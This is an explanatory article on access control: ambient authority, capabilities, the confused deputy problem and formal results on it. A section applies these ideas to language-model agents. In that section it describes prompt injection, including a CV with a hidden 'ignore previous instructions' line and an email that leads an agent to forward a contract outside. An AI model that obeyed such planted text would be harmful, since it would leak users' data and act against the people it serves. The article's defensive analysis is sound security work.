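# Ambient and explicitly designated authority in software and AI agents

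## Two ways a program can be allowed to act

Access control is the part of a computer system that decides whether a program may do what it is trying to do, such as read a file, send a message or refund an order. The system can check which identity the program runs under and allow the requests that identity is permitted to make. Security researchers call this ambient authority, because the authority surrounds the program and applies to its requests without the program having to select it. The system can also base the decision on a reference that the program presents to one particular resource. The reference carries the right to use that resource, and this is called explicitly designated authority.

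Both ideas date from the mid-1960s, and today's operating systems contain both. They have become a practical question again because language-model agents act on files, mailboxes and accounts by writing out the name of each one.

### The basic terms

A process is a running program. On Unix and related systems such as Linux, every process runs under a user identity, a number that ties it to an account. A program that Alice starts normally gets Alice's number. An access control list, which the system keeps with a resource, records which identities may use that resource and how. A file's list might let Alice read and write but let Bob only read. Traditional Unix permission bits are a compact form of access control list, with one entry each for the file's owner, a group and everybody else.

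A file name, or path, is a string of characters such as `/home/alice/foo.txt` that identifies a file. Anyone can type any path, so a path alone gives no right to open the file. When a process opens a file, it gets back a file descriptor, which the Linux man-pages' *open(2)* defines as a small nonnegative integer that indexes a table of the process's open files. A process that makes up the number 7 gets an error unless its table already has an entry there. A reference like this, to a resource that someone has already opened, is called a handle.

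Designation means specifying a resource, and authority is the ability to affect it. Authority is a little broader than permission. In a mailing-list exchange between Nicol, Karp and Miller (2026), Karp gave the example of a service that updates a database when someone calls it. The caller has permission to call the service, and through the service it has authority to change the database.

A capability joins the two. The essay Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) defines it as one object that says which resource is meant and also grants the right to use that resource in some particular way. A capability to read a file is therefore a different thing from a capability to write the same file. Capabilities also have to be unforgeable, meaning that nobody can create one for a resource they cannot already reach, and this is where paths fail. A file descriptor comes close to being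 a capability for a file. (Linux also uses the word "capabilities" for the separate pieces into which it divides the administrator's powers, which is a different idea.)

### Copying a file, twice

Suppose Alice wants to copy `foo.txt` into `bar.txt`. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005), in *The Structure of Authority*, compared two Unix commands that do this. The first is `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, and it runs as follows:

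1. The shell, which is the program that reads Alice's typed commands, starts `cp` and passes it two strings, "foo.txt" and "bar.txt".
2. `cp` calls `open()` on the first string and asks for read access.
3. The kernel, the core of the operating system, turns the string into a file. It starts at the process's current directory, or at the root if the path begins with a slash, and looks up one component at a time. Each directory on the way must grant the process search permission.
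4. At the file itself, the kernel compares the process's user ID with the file's owner. If they match, the owner's permission bits apply. If not, the group's bits apply where the process belongs to the group, and everybody else's bits apply otherwise.
5. If those bits grant reading, `open()` returns a descriptor. `cp` then goes through the same procedure for "bar.txt", this time asking for write access.

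The Linux man page *path_resolution(7)* describes the lookup and the permission check. Neither step depends on what Alice asked for. The kernel has a user ID and a string, and a string that names Alice's private keys would pass as easily as "foo.txt". If `cp` has a bug, or someone has tampered with it, the check does not protect anything Alice can open.

The second command is `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`. The angle brackets are instructions to the shell, and `cat` never receives the two file names. The shell opens both files before `cat` starts, and the kernel runs the same check against Alice's user ID. A new process inherits duplicates of its parent's descriptors, as the notes in *man 2 open* explain, and by default those descriptors stay open when the process starts running a different program. So `cat` starts with `foo.txt` already open as its input and `bar.txt` as its output, and it only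 has to read from one and write to the other.

A process can inherit a descriptor or, when it is already running, receive one from another process. Kerrisk explains in *unix.7* that the sender passes a reference to the open file rather than the descriptor's number.

Once a file is open, the right to use it comes from the descriptor and no longer depends on the file's name or permission bits. Two details in the manual show this. If someone later deletes the path or points it at a different file, the descriptor still refers to the original (which matters for attacks that swap a file between the check and the use). A program that creates a file with read-only permission bits may still get a descriptor it can write to, because the bits apply only to later attempts to open the file.

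Miller and colleagues compared the least authority that each command needs. `cat` needs to read one file and write another. `cp` receives names, so it must already be able to open any file that Alice might name. It therefore needs at least all of her access to the file system, a level of authority they called "so broad as to make achieving security hopeless".

On an ordinary Unix system, both commands run with all of Alice's authority, and nothing stops `cat` from calling `open()` on her other files. However, `cat` would still work without the general power to open files, while `cp` would not. The shell would still need all of Alice's authority, because it turns the file names she gives it into open files. The second design therefore still relies on ambient authority, but only in the shell, which Alice deals with directly. The programs it starts don't need it.

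The same choice arises in graphical programs. When someone picks a document in an "Open" dialog, the operating system, which usually provides the dialog, gives the word processor a path string. The word processor then passes the string back to the operating system to open the file. Habitat Chronicles points out that this round trip is odd, because the system had already identified the file and then discarded that information. If the dialog returned an open file handle instead, the person would notice no difference. The word processor could still ruin that document, but if it had no other authority, it could not encrypt the rest of the disk or send anything over the network.

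### A compiler with two authorities

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example of a program that cannot specify which of its authorities it is using. About eleven years earlier, at the timesharing company Tymshare, the operators had given a Fortran compiler permission to write files in its own system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records. The compiler had authority from both its user and the operators, but no way to specify which one it was using for each file.

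This danger differs from the one in `cp`, where all the authority comes from Alice and the worry is that the program is faulty or malicious. Hardy's compiler was neither, and by Hardy's account its code for writing the debugging output was correct until the operators added the licence. Under a capability design, the compiler would hold one reference to the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user with no right to write the billing file would have no reference to that file to hand over. Security engineers now use Hardy's phrase "confused deputy" for any program that has authority from several sources and is led into using one source's authority for another's purpose.

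### Language-model agents and tool calls

A language model takes in text and produces more text. A language-model agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop and connects it to tools, which are functions such as searching the web, editing files or sending mail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes these agents as turning goals in ordinary language into plans, choosing tools from written descriptions, and revising their actions as results come back.

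The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software executes. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". For a tool that the developer supplies, the application sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools with the inputs each one accepts. The model replies with the name of a tool and a set of arguments. The application runs the operation with those arguments and sends back the result. This repeats until the model replies without asking for another tool. Anthropic's own servers run a few tools, such as web search.

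In OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, a model asked about the weather in Paris returns a call to `get_weather` with "Paris" as the tool argument for location. Little depends on that argument. But sample code in the same guide also handles a `send_email` tool with arguments for the recipient and the body. The recipient argument, a string generated by the model, determines who gets the email.

Whether the mail goes out depends on the application, which typically has a standing credential for the mailbox. Surapani and colleagues note that four parties may be separate here: the user who requested the task, the component that chooses the action, the software that holds the credentials, and the service that receives the request. As with `cp`, the program takes names and acts on them with broad standing authority. The agent's case is somewhat worse because its model composes the names from whatever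 it has read, whereas Alice typed the names for `cp` herself.

The design advice for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, covers both designs. A shopping server can create a basket, return an identifier for it, and rely on the model to repeat that identifier in later calls. The protocol's documentation calls the identifier a handle, though it is an ordinary string and not an operating-system reference. If the server authenticates its callers, then "a handle is a name, not a capability", and the server should check on every call whether the caller may use the basket. If the server does not authenticate callers, the string alone grants access, and the documentation recommends making it too random to guess and letting it expire. A random string is still weaker than a descriptor, because anyone who sees it can use it and language models routinely repeat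 strings.

OpenAI's guide also recommends a design closer to `cat`. If the application already knows which order the customer is looking at, the refund tool should take no arguments, and ordinary code should fill in the order number. The guide recommends this to reduce the model's work, not for security, but the design also prevents any text the model writes from redirecting the refund to another order. The application behind the tool may well still be able to refund any order in the shop.

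### Prompt injection

The central security problem for agents is prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it treats the candidate's text as a command from the recruiter.

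Databases once had a similar problem, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Developers can prevent that by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent separation. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between what the developer wrote and what a stranger wrote. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume that an attacker who can reach the model can reach its tools. David C reasons from how the models work, and cautiously concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

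Suppose Alice asks an agent to summarize her inbox, and one message contains a request to forward her latest contract to an outside address. If the model follows the request, it writes a `send_email` call with that address as the recipient. The application checks whether its credential allows sending mail, finds that it does, and sends the contract. The outside address has the same role here as the billing file's name in the earlier example.

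Hardy's remedy does not carry over to this case unchanged. The compiler's programmer could decide in advance, in code, which capability to use for each output. In an agent, the model chooses among the available references, and the stranger's text has influenced the model. If the agent's only reference permits nothing but replies to one colleague, the agent cannot send the contract to the stranger, but it may still send the colleague something that Alice never meant to send.

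Capability designers have a maxim, "no designation without authority", meaning that anyone who can refer to a resource should thereby have the right to use it. The effect is fairly clear when copying a file, because `cat` needs access only to the two files, while `cp` needs all of Alice's access. Alice chooses both files before `cat` starts, but an agent often learns which file or recipient it needs only partway through a task, from text someone else wrote. Someone or something must then decide whether to give it the reference.

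## The conceptual argument for joining reference and permission

Hardy's version of the maxim was "don't separate designation from authority". Habitat Chronicles quotes it with approval but adds that it mainly helps people who already understand it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) works out the reasoning behind it. The paper argues against three common beliefs: that access control lists and capabilities are formally equivalent, that capability systems cannot confine a program, and that nobody can withdraw access after handing over a capability. Its argument about designation starts from the first of these beliefs.

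### The access matrix and the direction of the arrows

In 1971 Butler Lampson described access rights as a table, the access matrix. Each row belongs to a subject, meaning a user or program that can hold rights, and each column belongs to a resource. Miller and colleagues gave this small example:

| | `/etc/passwd` | `/u/markm/foo` | `/etc/motd` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | read | write | nothing |
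| Bob | read | nothing | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

A system can store this table by column, so that each file keeps its own access control list. The list for `/etc/motd` contains Bob and Carol. If the system stores the table by row instead, each subject has a list of capabilities, and Bob's list contains `/etc/passwd` and `/etc/motd`. The two designs are not equivalent, but they are easy to mistake as such because the cells are the same either way. The security researcher David Wagner says in the paper that he once believed they were equivalent.

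Miller and colleagues objected that the table is a snapshot that leaves out the rules by which rights change, and that it hides which way the references point. With access control lists, Bob's entry is stored with the file and refers to Bob, so the reference runs from the file to Bob. Bob still has to say which file he wants, and because he has no reference to it, the system needs a separate namespace for files, such as paths. A path can't carry the right to open the file, because that right is recorded in the file's list. With capability lists, the reference runs from Bob to the file, and one entry can both identify the file and authorize Bob to read it.

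A system has Property A, "no designation without authority", if designating a resource always conveys the authority to use it. Miller and colleagues argued that no system of access control lists can have this property. Suppose such a system gave each file a long random name and disclosed it only to the people on the file's list. Any of them could pass the name to an outsider, who could then refer to the file but not open it. Removing the list check would fix that, but the names would then work as capabilities.

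Storing rights by row makes Property A possible but does not guarantee it. Bob's program could hold a capability for `/etc/motd` and still ask for the file by its path, leaving the system to search Bob's list for a matching entry.

The arrows also affect who counts as a subject. An access control list has to name subjects, and whoever edits it has to know the current ones, which is hard when programs start and stop every second. Systems with access control lists therefore usually treat user accounts as the subjects, because accounts seldom change, and every program Alice runs counts as Alice. A capability list belongs to its subject, so a system can give each running program its own.

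### Four models of access control

Two of the paper's four models are the ones above, lists as columns and capabilities as rows. Another is the common picture of capabilities as keys. In this model, each resource is a locked door, people carry keys they can copy but not forge, and anyone opening a door must choose both a key and a door.

The keys picture introduces Property D, "no ambient authority". A system has this property if a subject must select which authority to use each time it performs an access. Without it, doors have no keys and open for people they recognize. Unix file permissions work like this, since `cp` presents no credential when it calls `open()`. The capabilities-as-rows model also lacks Property D, because it doesn't require the subject to specify which entry it is using.

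In the remaining model, object capabilities, a capability is roughly what programmers call a reference to an object, and a program can act on an object only by sending a message along such a reference. Suppose Alice wants Bob, a printer, to print Carol, a document. Alice needs capabilities to both, because she sends a message along her capability to Bob and includes her capability to Carol in it. In the keys model, by contrast, Alice can give a copy of her key to anyone.

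| Property | Lists as columns | Capabilities as rows | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Designating a resource always conveys authority | no, impossible | possible, not required | no | yes |
| B. Subjects can create new subjects | not in practice | in practice | yes | yes |
| C. Subjects manage their own authorities | not in practice | in practice | yes | yes |
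| D. Subjects must select the authority they use | no | no | yes | yes |
| E. Resources are also subjects | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
| F. Passing on an authority requires access to the recipient | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |

Another property, G, is whether new resources can appear while the system runs. All four models allow this, but the "POSIX capabilities" of Unix-like systems do not, because they are a fixed set of flags. One flag lets a program change the owner of any file on the machine. Running each program with the least privilege it needs requires both B and G, since a system can't limit one run of a program to one new file unless it can single out both the run and the file.

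Property F is the response to the belief about confinement. In 1984 W. E. Boebert described a system with two clearance levels, where high-level programs may read low-level data but must not write there. A low-level program could store its own write capability in a low-level memory segment. A high-level program could then read the capability and use it to write secrets to the low level. Miller and colleagues accepted this reasoning for systems where a capability is a string of bits that can travel wherever data can. But they noted that KeyKOS and EROS, two capability operating systems, keep capabilities separate from data, so a program allowed to read low-level data doesn't thereby obtain capabilities. Boebert's objection does apply to the random basket identifiers in the Model Context Protocol's advice, because they are strings.

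### Why a deputy has to select its authority

Miller and colleagues simplified Hardy's story so that the compiler has permission to write the billing file itself, here called BILL. Their case against ambient authority has four steps:

1. A deputy holds authority from several parties, each of which granted it for some purpose.
2. To act safely for one of them, the deputy must use each authority only for its own purpose.
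3. It can do that only if it can tell its authorities apart and specify which one it is using.
4. Under ambient authority it can't specify this, because the system checks each request against everything the deputy's identity may do.

Now suppose every write requires a key. The compiler keeps its own key to BILL for billing and accepts a key from the user for the debugging output. As long as the compiler uses each key for its intended purpose, a user with no key to BILL can't get debugging text into BILL.

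An obvious reply to the fourth step is that the compiler could check with the system whether this user may write BILL, and refuse to write if not. Programmers do write such checks. However, the check has to apply the system's rules correctly everywhere the compiler opens a file for someone else, and the answer has to stay true until the write happens. The programmer then has to track purposes by hand, which is possible but easy to get wrong.

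Keys alone don't solve the problem either, because anyone can name a door without holding its key. Suppose the user supplies only the name BILL, and the compiler tries every key on its ring. Its own billing key fits, and the debugging output goes into the billing file as before. The compiler presented a key, but chose it without considering what the key was for. Miller and colleagues suggested labelling each key with its purpose on arrival. To do that, the compiler has to know which request the key came with, and it can't know this if keys are added to the ring with no link to a request.

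Property A deals with both difficulties. It lets a user refer to BILL only by handing over a capability for it, as in Hardy's remedy. The request also carries the authority, so the compiler can determine what that authority is for.

Property A implies Property D. Every request for access must designate a resource, so if designators and authority are inseparable, every request also includes authority. The requester therefore chooses the authority by choosing the designator. Property D doesn't imply Property A. In the keys model, people must select a key, which satisfies Property D, but they can name any door, which violates Property A.

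The row on confused deputies in the paper's table is labelled "hopeless without D, best if A". Unix file permissions, capabilities as rows and POSIX capabilities get "danger"; keys and SPKI, a scheme of signed certificates, get "better"; and file descriptors and object capabilities get "best". These grades come from reasoning about the designs, not from counting bugs. "Hopeless" seems too strong for a program whose author checks carefully, but it fairly describes the protection the system itself provides.

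Capability systems do not fully prevent confused deputies. A programmer can still send the debugging output to the statistics file by mixing up two capabilities, and researchers have since constructed formal counterexamples in which deputies stay confused under capability rules. In practice, a compiler on a capability system might also hold a capability to a whole directory, accept a file name from the user as text, and look that name up in the directory. The operating system would still enforce Property A, but the compiler would have created a small namespace in which a name again carries no authority. An agent has the same problem if it turns a stranger's text into a reference by searching the capabilities it holds.

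### Where the terms came from

The design is much older than this argument for it. *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004) credits the word "capability" to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1965), an MIT report that became a journal article in March 1966, describes a computer shared by many people. Each computation has a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and records what the computation may do with it, for example read it but not write it. A program refers to a segment by its entry's position in the list, so it can't address a segment that has no entry. The C-list therefore joined reference and permission about a decade before the incident at Tymshare.

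Dennis and Van Horn also added directories so that people could use readable names. A program could name any user and receive a capability for that user's top directory. From there it could load any item the owner had marked as free, but a request for an item marked private would fail. Miller and colleagues list this design among the systems with all seven properties. That seems right for the C-list but is less clear for the directories, because a program could name a private item there without having the right to use it. A defender could answer that the name is only a message to the directory, a separate object that may reject the request.

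Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, followed Maurice Wilkes in dividing protection systems into list-oriented and ticket-oriented ones. A clerk checking customers against a list of credit accounts is an example of the first, and a lock and key is an example of the second. Their glossary defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter's right to "the object named in the ticket", so the ticket both identifies the object and proves the right to access it. They noted that a ticket holder can choose the ticket while deciding what to access, whereas a guard with a list has to search it, and they saw this mostly as an advantage in speed. They also observed that most real systems use lists where people set the rights and tickets at lower levels. Unix still does this when it checks a file's permissions once and then returns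 a descriptor.

Miller and colleagues think that the lock-and-key picture helped to spread the mistaken beliefs about confinement and revocation in capability systems. Both beliefs are true of keys. Hardy had heard of capabilities before the compiler incident and thought them "neat and tidy", but by his account it took the incident to show that they were necessary.

### Two definitions of ambient authority

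Miller and colleagues defined ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". Under another definition, also used on the capability mailing lists, a program uses ambient authority if its request only has to name the objects and the operation for a permitted action to succeed. A name here means a reference that contains no authorizing information and that any program could use.

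The two definitions agree about `open()`, but they led to different conclusions in a 2009 argument about Codezero, an operating-system kernel whose threads each held a list of capabilities. To send a message, a thread passed the recipient's number, and the kernel searched the sender's list for a matching capability. On a public mailing list, Mason (2009) called this ambient authority, only finer-grained than a user account. Codezero's designer, Bahadir Balban, replied with the name-based definition, under which ambient authority is available for any subject to request by name. Balban argued that Codezero instead kept designation and authorization together in the capability and checked it on every operation. Mason answered that a process could still exercise any of its authority in error, because the kernel determined which capability applied. Mason admitted that this was a qualitative point.

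Mason's view seems right even under Balban's definition. The sender had to supply only a thread number, which is just a name, and nothing to show that it had permission. Codezero refused senders without a matching capability, but Unix also refuses users who are not on a file's list, and Unix file permissions are the standard example of ambient authority. Codezero implemented the model of capabilities as rows, with the kernel searching the program's capabilities for a match.

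Signed certificates are harder to classify. An SPKI certificate specifies a resource and a kind of access, and a program must choose a certificate and present it to gain access. The resource's name alone is not enough to gain access, so neither definition counts this as ambient authority. But the name appears in the certificate as readable text, which anyone can copy without the certificate. SPKI therefore has Property D and lacks Property A. Miller and colleagues thought programs could still avoid confusion if each certificate arrived with its request and each program kept its own labels for the certificates. But SPKI had no specific way to bind a certificate to a request securely.

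A file descriptor passes the name-based test even though any process can write down the number 3, because the number means something different in each process and so others cannot use it to name the same file. Shapiro made this point in a 2005 exchange that Courtès (2005) quotes, saying that guessing such numbers is harmless provided that the namespace is private. Shapiro added that Unix had given the word "descriptor" to the wrong thing, since the table entry is the real descriptor and the number only points to it. A descriptor is explicit authority between processes, but it does not protect the parts of one process from each other. Two libraries inside one program share the table, so either can write to descriptor 3 whether or not anyone meant it to.

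Whether a browser cookie carries ambient authority depends on who counts as the subject. A website gives the browser a secret string when someone logs in, and the browser sends it back with later requests. From the website's side, the cookie looks like a key that the browser presents. But a page from a different site can sometimes trigger a request to the first one, and the browser may attach the cookie automatically. That page supplied only an address and an operation, so the authority is ambient under both definitions. The resulting attack, called cross-site request forgery, is a confused deputy attack with the browser as the deputy.

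The definitions give different results for cloud profiles. Command-line tools for cloud services let people store several sets of credentials under names such as `staging` and `production` and pick one for each command. Someone who types `production` has selected an authority, so the command passes the selection test. But the authority is ambient by the name-based test, because the profile's name contains no secret and any program running under the same account can usually give that name and have the tool find the credential.

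Choosing a profile does select which authority a program uses, but only coarsely. A program that works for two customers can use a separate profile for each, so that a request from one does not reach the other's data. Hardy's compiler would have been safe with two profiles, one for the operators and one for the user, if it had opened the debugging file under the user's. But a profile that covers two storage folders equally does not separate them, so a command that names the wrong folder will still succeed.

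The selection-based definition is better for the argument about deputies, because the third step depends on it. Applying it requires specifying who does the selecting and how much each selection covers. The name-based definition is easier to check from outside, since an auditor can see whether a request contains anything more than names and an operation.

### Permission and authority

*Capability Myths Demolished* uses "authority" for a subject's ability to access a resource. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) draws a finer distinction between permission, which is what a program may do directly to an object it can access, and authority, which is all the effects it can cause, including effects through other programs. If Alice may read `/etc/passwd` and sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. His authority depends on what Alice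 may read, whether she may talk to him, and how she behaves.

In these terms a capability conveys permission, and the resulting authority depends on what the object does when someone uses it. The maxim would be stricter as "no designation without permission". Hardy's user never had permission to write the billing file but had authority to damage it, because the compiler would do the writing. Property A prevents the user from causing that damage by naming the file, but it doesn't limit what else the compiler might do on a user's behalf.

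Even specialists find the distinction between permission and authority hard to define. Nicol (2026), in *Permity*, used permission to mean what a policy allows and authority to mean what the machinery makes possible, and proposed the word "permity" to cover both. Karp objected that this was a different distinction and added another example to the database one, a home page that every visitor can see although only the administrator and the web server have permission to read its file. A person who looked only at permissions might think it safe to put secrets in that file.

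Matt Rice, another participant in the discussion, preferred "ability" for effects that nobody authorized, because "authority" sounds like approval. Miller thought the existing words were fine and the distinction hard to teach, and conceded that "even among ourselves we misstate it". The argument about deputies works with either word, though Rice has a point about ordinary English. Miller also described the confused deputy as one of many bugs in which a participant ends up with more authority than anyone intended. On that description, joining reference and permission remedies one kind of bug among many.

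### The ambient authority that remains

A reasonable objection is that no system removes ambient authority entirely. A running program uses processor time without presenting anything to authorize it, and it starts with references it did not choose.

The point about processor time is correct under the selection definition. Miller and Shapiro put computation outside the permission system. In their model, a program can affect the rest of the world only by sending messages along its references, but it may compute freely with whatever it knows. If Alice can work out a number, "whether 3 or your private key, she can have it". They also set aside covert channels, in which programs communicate through side effects such as timing. Dennis and Van Horn gave each user an allotment of computing resources and charged each program's use to the user it ran for, so even the original capability design managed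 processor time by identity.

This only slightly weakens the argument about deputies, which concerns requests that refer to particular resources. It matters more for a service that uses its own allotment to handle a stranger's heavy request. The stranger has named nothing improper, but the service has still used its own authority for someone else's purpose.

In Miller and Shapiro's model, a loader creates each new program from its code and a table of all its initial references. The program doesn't choose what goes into the table, but it has to specify an entry each time it uses one. Neither definition counts authority from these initial references as ambient, since both definitions concern how a program uses authority, not how it got it.

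The table can be very large, though. Dennis and Van Horn's system gave every computation it created for a user a capability to that user's top directory, with the powers of an owner, so each computation could reach everything the user owned. A system can therefore have both Property A and Property D and still start every program with access to all of the user's files. Dennis and Van Horn's system also allowed a program to start another with only selected capabilities, which they suggested for testing code likely to be faulty.

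## What has been proved about the maxim

Karp (2026), in *Confused deputy*, asked a mailing list whether anyone had proved that a capability system can't contain a confused deputy. Miller replied that the argument in the 2003 paper was "precise but non-formal". Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) had already published a formal treatment, *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They defined a very small programming language, stated exactly what counts as a confused deputy attack in it, and proved that the maxim blocks some of these attacks but not others.

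### A small language with owned memory

Memory in this language consists of locations, each holding one value and owned by a principal. A principal is a user or a piece of code with its own authority. The language ranks principals, although some pairs may be unranked. A program is a series of commands, each of which runs on behalf of one principal. Commands can assign a value, branch on a condition or repeat in a loop.

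In the paper, a value is a number, a boolean, or a reference to a location. Read and write references are separate, and W_r denotes the write reference for location r. The policy allows code running for principal P to write to r only if P ≥ O(r), meaning that P ranks at or above r's owner.

No such policy applies to reading, since code may read through any read reference it has. The results therefore concern damage to data, not leaks. If a deputy copies a secret to a place where the attacker can see it, that isn't an attack under the study's definition.

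### Two places to put the check

Rajani and colleagues gave the language two semantics, or sets of rules for how its programs run. Both enforce the same policy, but at different times.

Under the access control semantics, the check happens when a command writes. Code may hold, copy and store a write reference to any location, and the program stops only if the code tries to write through a reference when the code's principal ranks too low.

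Under the capability semantics, the check happens whenever the code produces a value. If the value is a write reference that the current principal may not use, the program stops. The write needs no further check, because no code can have a reference it isn't entitled to use. This is how the paper models Property A.

Real capability systems usually rely on unforgeable references instead of inspecting every value, but a careless partner can still pass a program a reference it shouldn't have. Rajani and colleagues therefore check values against an explicit policy. If a program's authority were defined as whatever references it obtains, a leak caused by a bug would count as authorized. They compare the check to Firefox's "security membrane", which intercepts objects passing between domains. It catches forged references as well as leaked ones, so it would work even in a language where programs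 can calculate memory addresses. It also takes a lot of computation, and they present it as an ideal model.

Theorem 1 states that the access control semantics allows every step that the capability semantics allows. The converse is false, and a one-line program shows why:

`W_r1 := W_r2`

This stores W_r2, the write reference to r2, in location r1. Suppose it runs for a principal that may write r1 but not r2. The access control semantics lets it finish, since it writes only to r1. The capability semantics stops it, because the principal is not allowed to hold W_r2, even just to store it. The Unix equivalent is saving a file's path in a file of your own when you can't open the file at that path, which is allowed.

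The theorem supports the 2003 claim that access control lists and capabilities are not equivalent, at least where the capabilities have Property A. Rajani and colleagues report that Chander, Dean and Mitchell had proved in 2001 that lists and capabilities as rows are equivalent, but in a model that lacked Property A.

The access control semantics allows more programs but is no weaker against direct attacks. Theorem 2 shows that under either semantics, code can change a location only if its principal ranks at or above the owner. The two semantics differ when a high-ranking principal's code acts on something that a lower-ranking principal left behind.

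A footnote in the paper equates Property D with the need to present W_r, which would mean that both semantics have the property. That seems wrong for the access control semantics, where any code can produce W_r for any location. The reference is therefore only a name, and the access decision depends on who is running.

### A definition of the attack

To test a program, Rajani and colleagues leave a gap in it where an attacker may insert any commands, which run at the attacker's own rank. They also fix a set of locations that the attacker would like to change. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if, in every run that finishes, at least one of these conditions holds for each of those locations:

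- The attacker has no control. The location ends up with the same value whatever commands the attacker inserts.
- The attacker could have written it directly. Some commands running alone at the attacker's rank would put that same final value there.

An attack requires that the attacker have some control but be unable to write the value directly, because an attacker who could write it would not need the deputy. The definition covers only outcomes, so it doesn't depend on what the deputy intended. It also covers only finished runs, so an attacker who merely makes the deputy stop hasn't violated it.

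Taken literally, this definition would rule out a compiler that works properly, because a longer source file produces a larger bill and the user therefore influences the billing file. The paper therefore lets a programmer mark a command as endorsed, meaning that it acts on someone else's input on purpose, and applies the definition only to stretches of the program that contain no endorsed command. Endorsement is a human judgement, and the theorems don't check whether the endorsed code calculates a sensible bill.

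### The compiler, and three attacks that get past the maxim

In the paper's version of the compiler story, the attacker runs first, at the lowest rank. It may write to two locations, one for the source program and one for a reference to where the output should go. It puts a reference to the billing file in the second location. The compiler then runs at the highest rank, compiles the source and writes the result through that reference.

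Under the access control semantics, the attack works. The attacker writes only where it is allowed to, and the compiler ranks high enough to write the billing file. The file's contents now depend on which source program the attacker chose, and the attacker couldn't have written to the file itself, so both conditions fail. Under the capability semantics, the program stops as soon as the attacker tries to produce the reference to the billing file. The attacker can leave only output references that it could have used itself, so the second condition always holds.

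In the other three attacks, the attacker never supplies a reference.

The attacker can supply the value instead. Suppose a deputy copies the contents of a location the attacker may write to into a protected location the attacker may not write to. If the attacker puts 42 in the first location, the deputy writes 42 to the protected one. Rajani and colleagues compare this to an attacker using a web server to get a database command into a protected database.

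The attacker can also control which branch a deputy's code takes. A deputy writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a flag that the attacker can set. The deputy's own code contains the reference to that location and both numbers, and the attacker only chooses which number the deputy writes.

The last attack exploits a reference that is already in memory when the program starts. A location that the attacker may write to contains a write reference to a protected location. The deputy fetches that reference and uses it to write a value taken from another location the attacker controls. The attack works even though the capability semantics prevent the attacker from creating the reference or reading it from memory.

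The paper calls the compiler case explicit designation, because the deputy gets the reference from the attacker. In implicit designation, the deputy already has the reference and the attacker influences what the deputy writes through it. The maxim blocks attacks by explicit designation but not by implicit designation.

These may not all be confused deputy attacks. In the 2026 thread, Karp defined a confused deputy as one that uses its permissions on a resource designated by somebody else. An attacker who supplies a number or sets a flag has designated nothing, so under Karp's definition the value and branch attacks are a different class of bug. "Implicit designation" seems a strained name for them. The finding that capabilities can't prevent every confused deputy attack therefore depends partly on a broad definition, but the attacks damage the protected data under either definition.

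The results also contradict the 2003 paper less than they may seem to. In its text, Miller and colleagues claimed only that Property A prevents one common type of these attacks, in which a malicious party designates a resource it isn't supposed to access. Rajani and colleagues read one of the paper's diagrams as suggesting that Property A prevents them all. Miller and colleagues also conceded that "no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs". They argued that the right properties make reliable programs more likely, which a proof about a small language can neither confirm nor refute.

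### What it takes to block everything

Theorem 4 gives conditions under which the capability semantics does prevent every attack that fits the broad definition. There are two:

1. Outside endorsed commands, no code that ranks beyond the attacker's reach contains a write reference to a protected location.
2. Memory contains no such reference when the program starts.

Under the capability semantics, the attacker already can't pass such a reference to the deputy. With the other two sources also closed, an unendorsed deputy never gets one, so it never writes to a protected location and can't be tricked into doing so.

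This is close to saying that a deputy is safe if it can't do anything worth attacking. Hardy's compiler would fail the conditions just by holding a reference to its own billing file outside an endorsed command. The paper acknowledges that its restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

They get further by tracking where values come from, an idea that some designs for AI agents now use. This approach adds a label to every value in the access control semantics. A constant in the code gets the highest label. A value read from memory gets a label no higher than either the location's owner or the label on the reference used to read it. When an unendorsed command writes to a location, the labels on the value and on the write reference must both rank at or above that location's owner. A number that came from the attacker's memory therefore can't go into a protected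 location, whoever writes it.

The simpler version of tracking ignores branches, so an attacker can still set the flag and choose between 41 and 42. Its general guarantee (Theorem 5) keeps the first condition above but relaxes the second by allowing dangerous references in locations that the attacker can write. The full version also labels the current point in the program. It lowers that label when the program enters a branch that depends on low-ranking data and restores it when the branch ends. Full tracking prevents every attack under the definition, with no conditions on the code or the memory (Theorem 6).

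| Does the attack succeed? | Access control semantics | Capability semantics | Tracking without branches | Full tracking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker supplies the reference | yes | no | no | no |
| Attacker supplies the value | yes | yes | no | no |
| Attacker steers a branch | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacker exploits a reference in memory | yes | yes | no | no |

Tracking requires the system to compute and store labels as the program runs, and full tracking also needs a stack of labels for nested branches. Rajani and colleagues say the simpler version can run far more efficiently, but they base this on earlier work on information flow, not on their own measurements.

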